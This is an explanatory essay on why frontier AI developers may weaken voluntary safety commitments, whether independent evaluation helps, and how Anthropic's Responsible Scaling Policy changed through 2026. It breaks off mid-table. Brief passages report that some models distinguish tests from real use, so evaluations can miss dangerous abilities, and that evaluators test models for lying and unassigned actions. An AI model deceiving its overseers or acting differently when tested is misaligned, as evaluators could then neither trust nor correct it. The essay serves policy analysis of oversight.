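# Collective-action problems in AI safety: shared independent evidence and the temptation to weaken commitments

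## The developers, the evaluators and the argument

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and most of them have published largely voluntary promises about how they will test those models and when they will hold one back. Keeping these promises takes money and time that a rival can save, so each company may have reason to relax its own even if all would prefer that everyone kept theirs. Economists call this a collective-action problem. One proposed remedy is evaluation by outsiders whom both the public and the companies can trust. Supporters hope these evaluations would show which companies keep their promises and help protect the whole industry from a harsh political reaction to one company's avoidable accident.

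### Who the parties are

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at performance no more than a year behind the best. The developers that matter most here are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Meta and xAI (now also called SpaceXAI).

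The outside evaluators are mostly small research organisations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Transluce are nonprofits. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive the people who run them. Two governments have their own evaluators, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have tested models before release and, according to Brundage and colleagues, found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

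None of these evaluators can require a developer to give them access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that developers largely decide what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. State legislatures have slowly begun to change this. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law that will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. In September 2026, California set up a scheme for approving evaluators, but developers do not have to hire one. A bipartisan bill in Congress would require an assessment every six months. Up to December 2026, then, any developer that gave American evaluators access did so voluntarily.

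### What developers promise and what evaluators can check

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise about testing, safeguards, or the conditions under which it will hold back a model. Under its Preparedness Framework, a typical example, OpenAI tests each new model for dangerous abilities and sorts the results into levels. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the next level, "Critical", it also promises safeguards during development. OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached a level and whether the safeguards are good enough.

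That example comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the policies that developers had published by December 2025. METR counted twelve, although twenty companies had by then agreed to publish one. Nine of the twelve included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described a broad public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company replaced that wording in 2026.

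Weakening a commitment means removing it, loosening it or not carrying it out. Anyone can spot a deleted sentence by comparing two versions of a policy. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether staff ran a promised test or skipped it to meet a launch date, and this is where independent evaluation could help most.

Independent evaluation is the assessment of models or safety practices by people the developer does not control. An evaluator usually gives a model a set of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), some tests measure what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology, and others check for bad behaviour such as lying or taking actions nobody assigned. Some evaluators assess the developer's safety procedures.

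Testing a model is different from checking whether a company has kept a promise. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming that a specific claim or commitment is true, and say that deeper audits need internal records, training details and interviews with staff. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two infeasible for now.

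Even the simpler job of testing a model has problems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous ability before release. Evaluators are also short of time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, wrote in its report on OpenAI's Astra model that it had agreed to five business days but got four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted states that a proper evaluation often needs at least twenty.

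### A lane full of potholes

Suppose ten households share a private lane in bad repair. Every £100 spent on repairs is worth £20 to each household, or £200 to the ten together. If all ten pay £100, each receives £200 of benefit and comes out £100 ahead. But a household that keeps its money while the other nine pay comes out £180 ahead. Whatever the neighbours do, paying costs a household £100 and gives it only £20 of extra benefit. If every household reasons this way, nobody pays and the lane stays in bad repair.

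This is a collective-action problem, in which all members of a group would gain if all cooperated, but each member gains individually by not cooperating. The repaired lane is a public good, something that benefits everyone in the group whether or not they helped pay for it. The household that drives on it without having paid is a free rider.

For AI developers, the closest equivalent to the lane is public confidence in the industry. Careful developers maintain it by testing their systems, accepting delays and giving up sales, but a careless developer can also benefit from it while it lasts.

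The argument about AI combines three claims, and any of them could be true while another is false. The temptation claim is that competition tempts each developer to weaken its commitments. The evidence claim is that trusted shared evidence would leave all the developers better off. The backlash claim is that one firm's preventable failure can lead to rules that harm the whole sector.

### The temptation claim

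OpenAI described this collective-action problem early, in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019). Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark wrote that each company might prefer to compete with safe systems, but many believe that doing so would risk letting a rival reach the market first. By cooperation they meant that developers would keep competing but take proper precautions. They listed five conditions that make this easier: trust between developers, large shared gains from safety, small losses for a careful firm if another cheats, small gains for the cheat, and large shared losses if things go wrong.

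*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), the longer paper behind the post, is more guarded. Careful development takes time, and lost time hurts a company badly only if being first is worth a lot. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield concede that it may not be. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and from clearer market signals, and may face more settled rules. Some business scholars hold that these advantages often outweigh the leader's. If that were true of AI, companies would have less reason to cut corners. The three therefore describe their work as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They also assume, as a worst case, that companies seek only profit, though they say they do not find this plausible.

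Seven years later Bengio and colleagues repeated the core of the claim, that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first. A developer that delays a release for more testing, for example, risks losing customers to a less cautious one. They also extended the point to countries, which may hesitate to adopt safety measures if they think others will not. They did not measure how often developers have acted on this incentive.

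Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, goes further, concluding that competition is already driving "a race to the bottom". Trout relies partly on a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. The survey is decent evidence that experts think the field neglects safety, but it reveals little about the cause, which could as easily be inexperience or optimism. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, and that anyone who claims it has must show this for the setting in question.

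The strongest evidence against the temptation claim would be a developer that kept an expensive promise while its rivals released models without doing the same. Evidence that buyers pay enough extra for safety to reward the careful firm would also count against it, as would a developer that weakened its promises under no pressure from rivals. Cases are harder to judge when a company drops a test and says the test had stopped being useful, because from outside this can look the same as cutting corners. A company's stated reasons don't settle the matter, since "our rivals forced us" is more flattering than "it cost too much". The timing of a change relative to rivals' releases is often better evidence.

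### The evidence claim

OpenAI argued in its 2019 post that developers are more likely to take precautions if they are confident that competitors will do the same, and that opening their systems to outside scrutiny is one way to build that confidence.

Five years later, Anthropic made the case for outside checks more directly in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024). It said its own safety policy was insufficient because such policies rest on decisions that single private firms make about themselves. It also said testing would have to be broadly trusted and apply to everyone developing frontier systems. That October, in *The case for targeted regulation*, it added that the public and lawmakers had no way to verify whether any AI company was following its policy. In both posts, Anthropic looked to the law for at least part of the answer. It expected some form of outside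 testing to become a legal requirement, so it was not relying on voluntary evaluation alone.

Evidence would make developers better off by making care financially rewarding. Brundage and colleagues describe a market in which the careful developer pays for safety and the careless one makes similar claims while spending less. Buyers cannot tell the two apart. If auditors could, business customers and government agencies could prefer the careful firm, and insurers could base their prices on the auditors' findings.

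The same authors warn that auditing costs money, and that if only some developers take part, the responsible ones carry the cost while the public remains exposed to the weakest firm. Auditing therefore has its own free-rider problem, since a developer that refuses all audits still shares in whatever confidence the audited firms earn for the industry. The paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would do some of this work. Their interest is a reason to rely more on actual cases than on their endorsement, though it does not make them wrong.

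Evidence might even make matters worse. An OpenAI paper describes a spiral in which one party loses trust and stops cooperating, and the others follow. An evaluator who reports that a rival has quietly dropped a safeguard gives every other developer a reason to drop theirs. For evidence to keep developers to their promises, a bad report must have consequences for the developer, such as lost customers, a penalty or lower standing with its peers. How severe those consequences must be is a question for formal models.

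It would count against the evidence claim if developers accepted evaluation but gained neither trust nor business from it, if they weakened their promises despite the evaluation, or if outsiders didn't believe the reports. A clean report followed by a failure that the evaluators should have caught would be worse than no report. The claim also may not hold for all developers. One with poor practices may lose more from exposure than it gains from a calmer industry, and a voluntary scheme would then lack the firm it most needed to include.

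### The backlash claim

Anthropic is the clearest source here. In a March 2024 post on third-party testing, it warned that "major incidents are likely to lead to extreme, knee-jerk regulatory actions", and that the resulting rules could be both stifling and ineffective. It added that a serious accident or misuse involving a single model would be likely to bring adverse regulation on the AI sector.

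In the October post, Anthropic again used the phrase "knee-jerk" and expressed the same fear of rules that hamper progress without preventing harm, but this time it blamed delay. It warned that governments that put off careful legislation may end up with bad legislation. That warning did not mention an accident, so only the March post supports the claim about failures, and it comes from a company that has a stake in how strict the eventual rules are.

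Others had come close to this argument before. Askell and colleagues noted in passing that unsafe products could lead to "burdensome regulation of the industry". The OpenAI post that accompanied their paper discussed damage to public trust but not hasty rules. Its example was Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, after which plant operators created a private body to inspect one another.

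Trout, who works for an AI insurance company and favours compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, argues that shared reputation links the backlash to the temptation to weaken commitments. The public tends to judge all firms in an industry by the conduct of one, which makes a good reputation a public good. A developer that cuts corners keeps the savings, but its competitors would bear most of the damage from an accident, so every developer takes less care than the group would want.

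Trout also gives the best reason for doubt. A government that regards AI as vital to the economy or to national security may rescue the industry after a disaster instead of punishing it. It is unlikely to do both, so the more likely a rescue looks, the less a developer has to fear from a backlash. Writing in late 2025, Trout had no major AI accident to cite and argued from nuclear power instead. The intrusions by AI agents in 2026 offer a first test within AI.

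Judging such cases requires fairly strict definitions of two terms. A preventable failure is a harmful event that known and affordable precautions would probably have stopped. Regulatory overreaction means rules or penalties, adopted after a failure, that either cost more than the risk they remove or fall on firms that were not at fault. Almost any industry-wide rule falls on some blameless firms, so comparing cost with risk is usually the more informative test.

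A failure counts against the backlash claim if the authorities do nothing, penalise only the firm responsible, or adopt rules whose safety benefits outweigh their burdens. The last of these is a real possibility. Researchers at OpenAI observed that airlines benefit commercially because governments are vigilant about safety and investigate every incident. Brundage and colleagues point out that outside scrutiny of products such as cars, aeroplanes and food often began only after major disasters, and they would like AI to have similar scrutiny.

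## A worked model of rivals, promises and shared evidence

The claims about temptation, evidence and backlash depend on how much a developer gains by weakening a commitment, how much it would lose in a backlash, and how much an evaluator could change either amount. Nobody has measured these amounts for AI developers, so the example below uses invented numbers to show how they depend on one another and where a developer's best choice changes.

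### Two firms and their promises

Suppose two developers earn 10 each, and each has promised to run a slow set of safety tests before every release. If only one weakens its promise, it reaches customers sooner and takes 3 from its rival's earnings. If both weaken their promises, neither gets ahead and no earnings change hands.

Weakening also raises the risk of a preventable failure. The risk is zero while both firms keep their promises, and each firm that weakens adds 10 percentage points. After a failure, politicians bring in rules that make every firm lose 20, including a firm that did nothing wrong. Each firm that weakens therefore adds 2 (10% of 20) to both firms' average loss.

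If both firms keep their promises, each earns 10. If one weakens, it earns 10 + 3 − 2 = 11 and its rival earns 10 − 3 − 2 = 5. If both weaken, the chance of a failure is 20%, the average loss is 4 and each earns 6.

If a firm expects its rival to keep its promise, it can earn 10 by keeping its own or 11 by weakening it. If it expects the rival to weaken, it can earn 5 by keeping its promise or 6 by weakening it too. Weakening earns 1 more in both cases, so both firms weaken and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept their promises. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

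A firm gains 1 by weakening its promise, because it takes 3 from its rival and adds 2 to its own expected losses. It ignores the 2 that it also adds to its rival's expected losses. A more damaging political response would change the firm's choice. If the response caused a loss of 30, a 10% chance of it would mean an expected loss of 3, which would cancel the gain. Above 30, keeping the promise would be better whatever the rival did. The firms have a collective-action problem whenever the loss is between zero and 30.

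A harsher backlash would therefore protect the promises better, provided the firms expected it. The government rescue that Trout thought possible would instead increase the temptation to weaken them. If a firm sees an even chance that the government will rescue the industry and impose nothing, it counts the response as 10 instead of 20, and its advantage from weakening its promise doubles to 2.

### Adding an evaluator

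With the rest of the model unchanged, an independent evaluator now checks both firms and publishes the findings. Some customers avoid a firm they know has dropped its tests, so a firm that weakens alone takes 1 from its rival instead of 3.

| What the firms do | Earnings without the evaluator | Earnings with the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their promises | 10 each | 10 each |
| One weakens | 11 for that firm, 5 for its rival | 9 for that firm, 7 for its rival |
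| Both weaken | 6 each | 6 each |

Keeping the promise is now the better choice whatever the rival does. A firm earns 10 by keeping its promise and 9 by weakening it if the rival keeps its own, and 7 rather than 6 if the rival weakens. The findings only had to push the gain from weakening below 2, because a firm that weakens still adds 2 to its own expected losses from a backlash. If firms expected a milder backlash, with a loss of 10, the findings would have to push the gain below 1.

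The drop in the gain from 3 to 1 depends on assumptions about customers as much as about evaluators. If customers ignore the findings, the gain stays at 3 and both firms keep weakening their commitments.

The evaluator's accuracy also matters. Suppose it catches half of all weakening, and a firm that escapes notice still gains 3. The average gain is then 2, equal to the firm's expected loss, so the evaluator has to catch more than half to deter weakening. If it catches only a third, the average gain is about 2.3, and the firm again does better by weakening. Detection could easily fall that far if models recognise a test, or if the evaluator has four days for a job that needs twenty.

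### Who pays for the evaluator

Suppose the evaluator costs 5. A firm that pays the whole bill earns 10 − 5 = 5, which is less than the 6 it earns when both firms weaken their commitments and nobody checks, so neither firm will pay alone. If they split the bill, each earns 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, which is more than 6.

Evaluation is a public good in this model, and the firms' incentive to fund it depends on its price. If it costs less than 4, either firm would pay for it alone if necessary, but would prefer that its rival pay. If it costs between 4 and 8, neither would pay alone, but sharing the cost is worthwhile, so they need an agreement. If it costs more than 8, it isn't worth the money even when they share it.

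Such an agreement should be easier to keep than the safety promises. If each firm pays 2.5 on condition that the other does, a firm that pulls out ends the evaluation and goes back to 6. An unpaid bill is also much easier to notice than a skipped test. The agreement fails if the evaluator would continue with only one firm's money, because then each firm has a reason to wait for the other to pay.

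Firms contribute access as well as money, and a firm that gives access alone can end up worse off. If the evaluator examines only one of the two firms, the findings cut that firm's gain from weakening but leave its rival's at 3. The open firm then keeps its promise and earns 5, while the closed firm weakens its own and earns 11. Even before paying for the evaluation, the open firm earns less than the 6 it would have earned if neither had let the evaluator in. It avoids this loss only if customers treat a refusal as a bad sign and avoid the closed firm too.

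### Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's five factors

Askell and colleagues set out the two-firm problem in general terms. Call a firm's earnings *a* if both keep their promises, *b* if it alone keeps its promise, *c* if it alone weakens, and *d* if both weaken. Let *p* be the probability it gives to its rival keeping its promise. Keeping its own promise is then the better choice when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

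Their five factors are the five ways to make this inequality favour keeping the promise. In the example without an evaluator, *a* is 10, *b* is 5, *c* is 11 and *d* is 6.

| Factor | Change | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High Trust | *p* rises | None |
| Shared Upside | *a* rises | Above 11, a firm does better to keep its promise if its rival does |
| Low Exposure | *b* rises | Above 6, a firm does better to keep its promise even if its rival weakens |
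| Low Advantage | *c* falls | Below 10, a firm does better to keep its promise if its rival does |
| Shared Downside | *d* falls | Below 5, a firm does better to keep its promise even if its rival weakens |

Even firms certain of each other's good faith could weaken their commitments, because each firm's payoff is 1 higher if it weakens, whatever its rival does. The evaluator succeeds by changing two payoffs. It raises *b* from 5 to 7, because a careful firm loses fewer customers to a careless one, and lowers *c* from 11 to 9.

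Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not generally race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it. This corresponds to a low *c* in the table, so the same reasoning applies.

Trust matters much more to a firm that wants to keep its promise as long as others keep theirs. Its staff may care about safety, for example, but not enough to watch a rival take the market. Suppose such a firm places an extra value of 2 on both firms keeping their promises, so that *a* is 12. It now prefers to keep its promise if its rival does (12 against 11) and to weaken it if its rival weakens its own (6 against 5). If both firms have these preferences, there are two stable outcomes, one in which both keep their promises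 and one in which both weaken them. Each firm keeps its promise when it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Evidence can hold such firms to their promises even if no firm loses customers, because it only has to reassure them. But a report that lowers a firm's estimate from 60% to 40% makes the firm weaken its promise, even if the report is wrong. Askell and colleagues see some value in forgiveness because a firm that overlooks one doubtful incident can stop a mistake from ending cooperation.

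### More firms and more years

With five firms in the market, the temptation to weaken grows if the total risk stays the same. Each firm that weakens then adds 4 points to the chance of a failure, which reaches 20% if all five do. A firm that weakens adds only 0.8 to its own expected losses, so its advantage from weakening rises from 1 to 2.2. The political response would have to cost 75, instead of 30, to deter it. The evaluator who was good enough for two firms no longer suffices, because a gain of 1 still exceeds the added loss of 0.8. If each firm instead adds 10 points, as before, the advantage stays at 1, but if all five weaken, the chance of a failure reaches 50% and their expected earnings fall to zero.

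Repeated play has the opposite effect. Suppose the two original firms face the same choice every year, and each keeps its promise until the other weakens, then weakens permanently. A firm that breaks its promise earns 11 instead of 10 in the first year, then 6 instead of 10 in every later year. It does at least as well by keeping its promise if the chance that the contest continues for another year is at least 20%. Two firms that expect to compete for a long time could therefore keep their promises without an evaluator.

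That result assumes that each firm immediately sees what the other has done. If a firm can weaken its commitment for two years before its rival notices, the necessary chance of continuing rises to 45%, and if it has five years, to 72%. An evaluator can help even if no customer reads the findings, because rivals notice a breach sooner.

Askell and colleagues agree that repetition makes cooperation easier, but warn that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a single contest. A firm that expects the next model to determine who leads the market has little reason to fear later retaliation.

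Firms or states may also trade restraint for knowledge. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a deal in which the less skilled rival gives up a risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of leading are high, it works only for some sizes of the skill gap.

### Authorities who can tell careful firms from careless ones

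The example so far assumes an extreme form of shared reputation, in which politicians punish both firms alike. (Researchers have tried to measure how strongly chemical makers' reputations are linked.) Suppose instead that the authorities exempt any firm that can show it kept its promise. A careful firm with a careless rival now earns 7 instead of 5, because it loses customers but escapes the new rules. That is more than the 6 it would earn by weakening its promise too.

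Even with the exemption, the stable outcome is that one firm keeps its promise and the other weakens, because a firm whose rival keeps its promise still earns 11 by weakening its own. To stop the second firm too, the authorities would have to raise the penalty above 30. For instance, they could charge 40 to the firms that weakened, which is what the two firms would have lost in total under rules that applied to everyone. A firm that weakened alone would then earn 9, so both would keep their promises.

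Authorities can do this only if they know who was careful. Askell and colleagues note that regulators who cannot judge how risky a system is may be too strict or too lenient. Independent evaluation could give them that information, which would benefit careful firms even if customers never changed their behaviour.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

The evaluator in the example reports on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) argues that evidence about a rival's capability, by contrast, can do harm. It models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so a team that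 wins with a safety level of 0.7 runs a 30% risk.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability decides most races, but when µ is small, a weaker team can easily overtake a stronger one by cutting precautions.

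Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others pick. Armstrong and colleagues compare three states of knowledge, and their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| | Teams know no capabilities, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, high enmity (µ = 3, *e* = 1) | 0% | 15% | 30% |
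| Skill matters little, lower enmity (µ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capability. Each team then has an even chance of winning, and in the upper row cutting safety by 0.01 raises that chance by only about 0.003, too little to justify the extra risk. When each team knows its own capability, only weak teams take risks. The strongest team still wins, so the danger comes mainly from races in which every team is weak.

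When capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, because at that level the second team no longer gains by cutting its own precautions to catch up. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Close races are therefore very dangerous even when all the teams are highly capable.

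The lower row shows an exception, in which public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when enmity is lower and skill brings little reward. Companies may be closer to this case, since losing a market to a rival is bad for them but much less bad than a disaster that harms everyone.

Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. In the upper row, five teams that know nothing about capabilities face a 40% chance of disaster, compared with zero for two. When each team knows only its own capability, the chance rises from 15% with two teams to 50% with five. Five teams are safer than two only if skill matters far more, with µ above about 7 at the same enmity, because it is then unlikely that all five are weak.

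Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, question the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, two states develop a dangerous military technology, and the winner depends partly on luck. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead raises a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, that chance is about 52% when decisiveness is 1 and 99% when it is 50.

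Public knowledge then leads states that are far apart to compete less, and states that are close to cut their precautions sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. Armstrong and colleagues' warning therefore applies best to a race in which a slight lead decides the outcome, and less well to developers that release a new model every few months and regularly overtake one another.

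### Evidence about safety, evidence about capability, and safer techniques

Neither of these race models includes published proof of a rival's precautions. The warning about too much information applies only to information about capability, so it is not a reason to avoid checking whether firms keep their promises. Ideally, an evaluator would publish evidence of a firm's precautions without revealing how far ahead the firm is.

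In practice the two are hard to separate. A report that a model can find software flaws that human experts miss reveals a danger to the public and the developer's progress to rivals. The developer can ask an evaluator to remove information from its report before publication. Such a redaction can keep rivals from learning how to go faster, but it can also hide a broken promise, so someone other than the developer has to be able to see which it does.

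Knowing how to make a system safer is different from knowing whether a rival has done so. The draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that whether better safety techniques reduce risk depends on how people respond. In its model, two states gain knowledge over time and decide in each period whether to use a technology or wait. A state that goes ahead can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning the race, but it carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival too.

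Suppose a cautious version carries a 2% risk of disaster and a powerful one 20%, and a state chooses the cautious one. New techniques then halve both risks. If 10% is low enough to tempt the state into using the powerful version, the actual risk rises from 2% to 10%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Once a state uses the most powerful version, it cannot move any further, so each later improvement makes everyone safer. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner because they are more willing to use the dangerous version in the first place.

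This gives developers a reason to attach conditions to shared safety research. If a firm promises to keep its total risk below a fixed level, and an evaluator can check this, the firm cannot use better techniques as an excuse to take on new risks that cancel out the whole improvement. A promise only to apply the best available techniques would not prevent this.

Stafford and colleagues also argue that a close race is not always the most dangerous kind. They find that when enmity is high, a capable state that is slightly behind may gamble to get ahead, and that the shared risk falls if it catches up. A state that is too far behind to win gives up and does not gamble.

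### An experiment with paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and based their main analysis on 338. Each person played a company competing against one other company.

In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

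A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback was the share of that player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time therefore faced a 30% risk.

A single round differs from the worked example because two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones. Over a whole race, though, the higher-risk groups faced a collective-action problem. Two players who stayed Safe for nine rounds, the average length under these rules, would earn 59 each. In the 60% group, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect to earn only about 27 each. Yet a player who made one Unsafe move in an otherwise Safe race would win the whole prize and could expect to earn about 103.

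Players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would help predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and people in it took somewhat more risks than those in the other two groups.

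In one of the analyses that the two researchers had not planned in advance, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. This looks like the firm that keeps its promise only if others do, but it may also reflect some pairs being more reckless than others. The planned analysis allows for such differences, and in it the effect is much smaller and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

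The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the result was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The experiment gives modest support to the idea that people copy a rival's risks, and very weak support to the idea that falling behind makes them reckless.

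Every player could see the rival's last move, accumulated risk and position in the race, and most choices were still Unsafe. The experiment therefore shows that people with full information can still take a great deal of risk when nobody outside the race acts on that information. Because every player had the information, the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without it.

### What the models leave out

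In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas in the worked example a failure hurts both firms through the backlash. The players were also individuals competing for a few pounds over a short session, not companies with boards, staff who may resign in protest, and reputations that took years to build.

Askell and colleagues list several simplifications in their analysis that also apply to the worked example. In practice, a firm can partly keep a promise, for example by running eight of ten tests. It can also weaken a promise unintentionally because it failed to foresee the effects of a budget cut. And a promise may be so vague that nobody can tell whether the firm has broken it. An evaluator cannot settle that kind of dispute by investigating further, so the developer would have to write a clearer promise.

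In the example, the evaluator is honest and nobody can shut it out, but real evaluators need developers' goodwill and may have reason to soften their reports. The firms in the example are also identical, whereas a market leader with a famous name may lose much more from a scandal than a newcomer, and may be more willing to pay for evaluation. The example also leaves out developers outside the scheme, such as foreign ones, that could take customers from both firms while they keep their promises.

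The model's largest omission is the harm a failure would do to the public, since the payoffs count only what the firms earn. Rules that cost the two firms a combined 40 might prevent harm worth 400, in which case they would not be an overreaction, or they might prevent almost none. A solution that suits the firms also does not always suit their customers. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is a collective-action problem for the companies in it, but consumers are glad when the companies fail to solve it.

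## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its removal in 2026

In the worked model, a firm either keeps its promise or weakens it. A real safety commitment has dozens of clauses, and a company can rewrite one while leaving the rest alone. Readers can trace such changes in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because the company keeps old versions online and lists what it changed in each. The most relevant clause was a promise to stop training more powerful models if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped that promise in its general form on 24 February 2026 and gave competition as one of its reasons.

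### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first version of the policy took effect in September 2023 and defined "AI safety levels" (ASLs), modelled loosely on the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Each level matches a set of dangerous abilities with the precautions they require. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning that it showed early signs of such abilities but was too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

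Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the precautions for the relevant level. It would test a model every three months and at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. If a test gave a warning and the security measures for the next level weren't ready, the company would stop training and check whether the warning was genuine. If it was, training would not resume until the company had defined the next level and put those measures in place. If a model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and consider deleting them.

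Anthropic called its main ASL-3 requirements "difficult, binding constraints" and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state racing towards an imminent catastrophe, but not for ordinary competition. In a footnote on how to measure risk, Anthropic wrote that the fact that other companies' models pose a danger "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to", and that it took this position to avoid a "race to the bottom".

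Anthropic also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would warn of an ASL-4 model. The timing mattered because a company that writes the rules after building the model already knows what it would lose by adopting each rule.

### What had changed by May 2025

Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the general promise to pause but relaxed some of the rules supporting it. According to the changelog in Anthropic's May 2025 version, the company doubled the testing interval to six months. It also dropped a fixed safety margin, saying the science of testing could not yet support one. Under the new version, early signs of self-copying led to more testing and faster preparation rather than automatically triggering stricter safeguards.

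In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level's tests in advance, saying the rule added "unnecessary complexity" because dangerous abilities do not come grouped in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of dangerous abilities whenever it upgraded its safeguards. A separate rule required Anthropic to describe the safeguards for each dangerous ability before training or deploying a model that had it, so the descriptions were now due before a model reached that level rather than the level below.

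Less than two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections. The company's policy still left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards to a future update. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) reported this as a broken promise. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated, and Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the abilities that would require ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the 2023 promise had also covered warning tests, which were still missing.

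Obsolete was right about the substance, but "quietly" is only partly fair. The newsletter added a correction saying that a marked-up copy on Anthropic's website discussed the change. The policy's changelog also recorded it plainly, though few people read changelogs.

Anthropic still had a promise to pause in May 2025, but in narrower terms. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic could use stopgaps that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't do that, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was in place.

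In another footnote, Anthropic went further. It wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. It would then publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. This was close to the reasoning Anthropic had rejected in 2023, so it had moved away from its earlier principle at least nine months before it removed the promise to pause.

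### What version 3.0 removed and added

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Most of the demanding safeguards are now in the second group, and the company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
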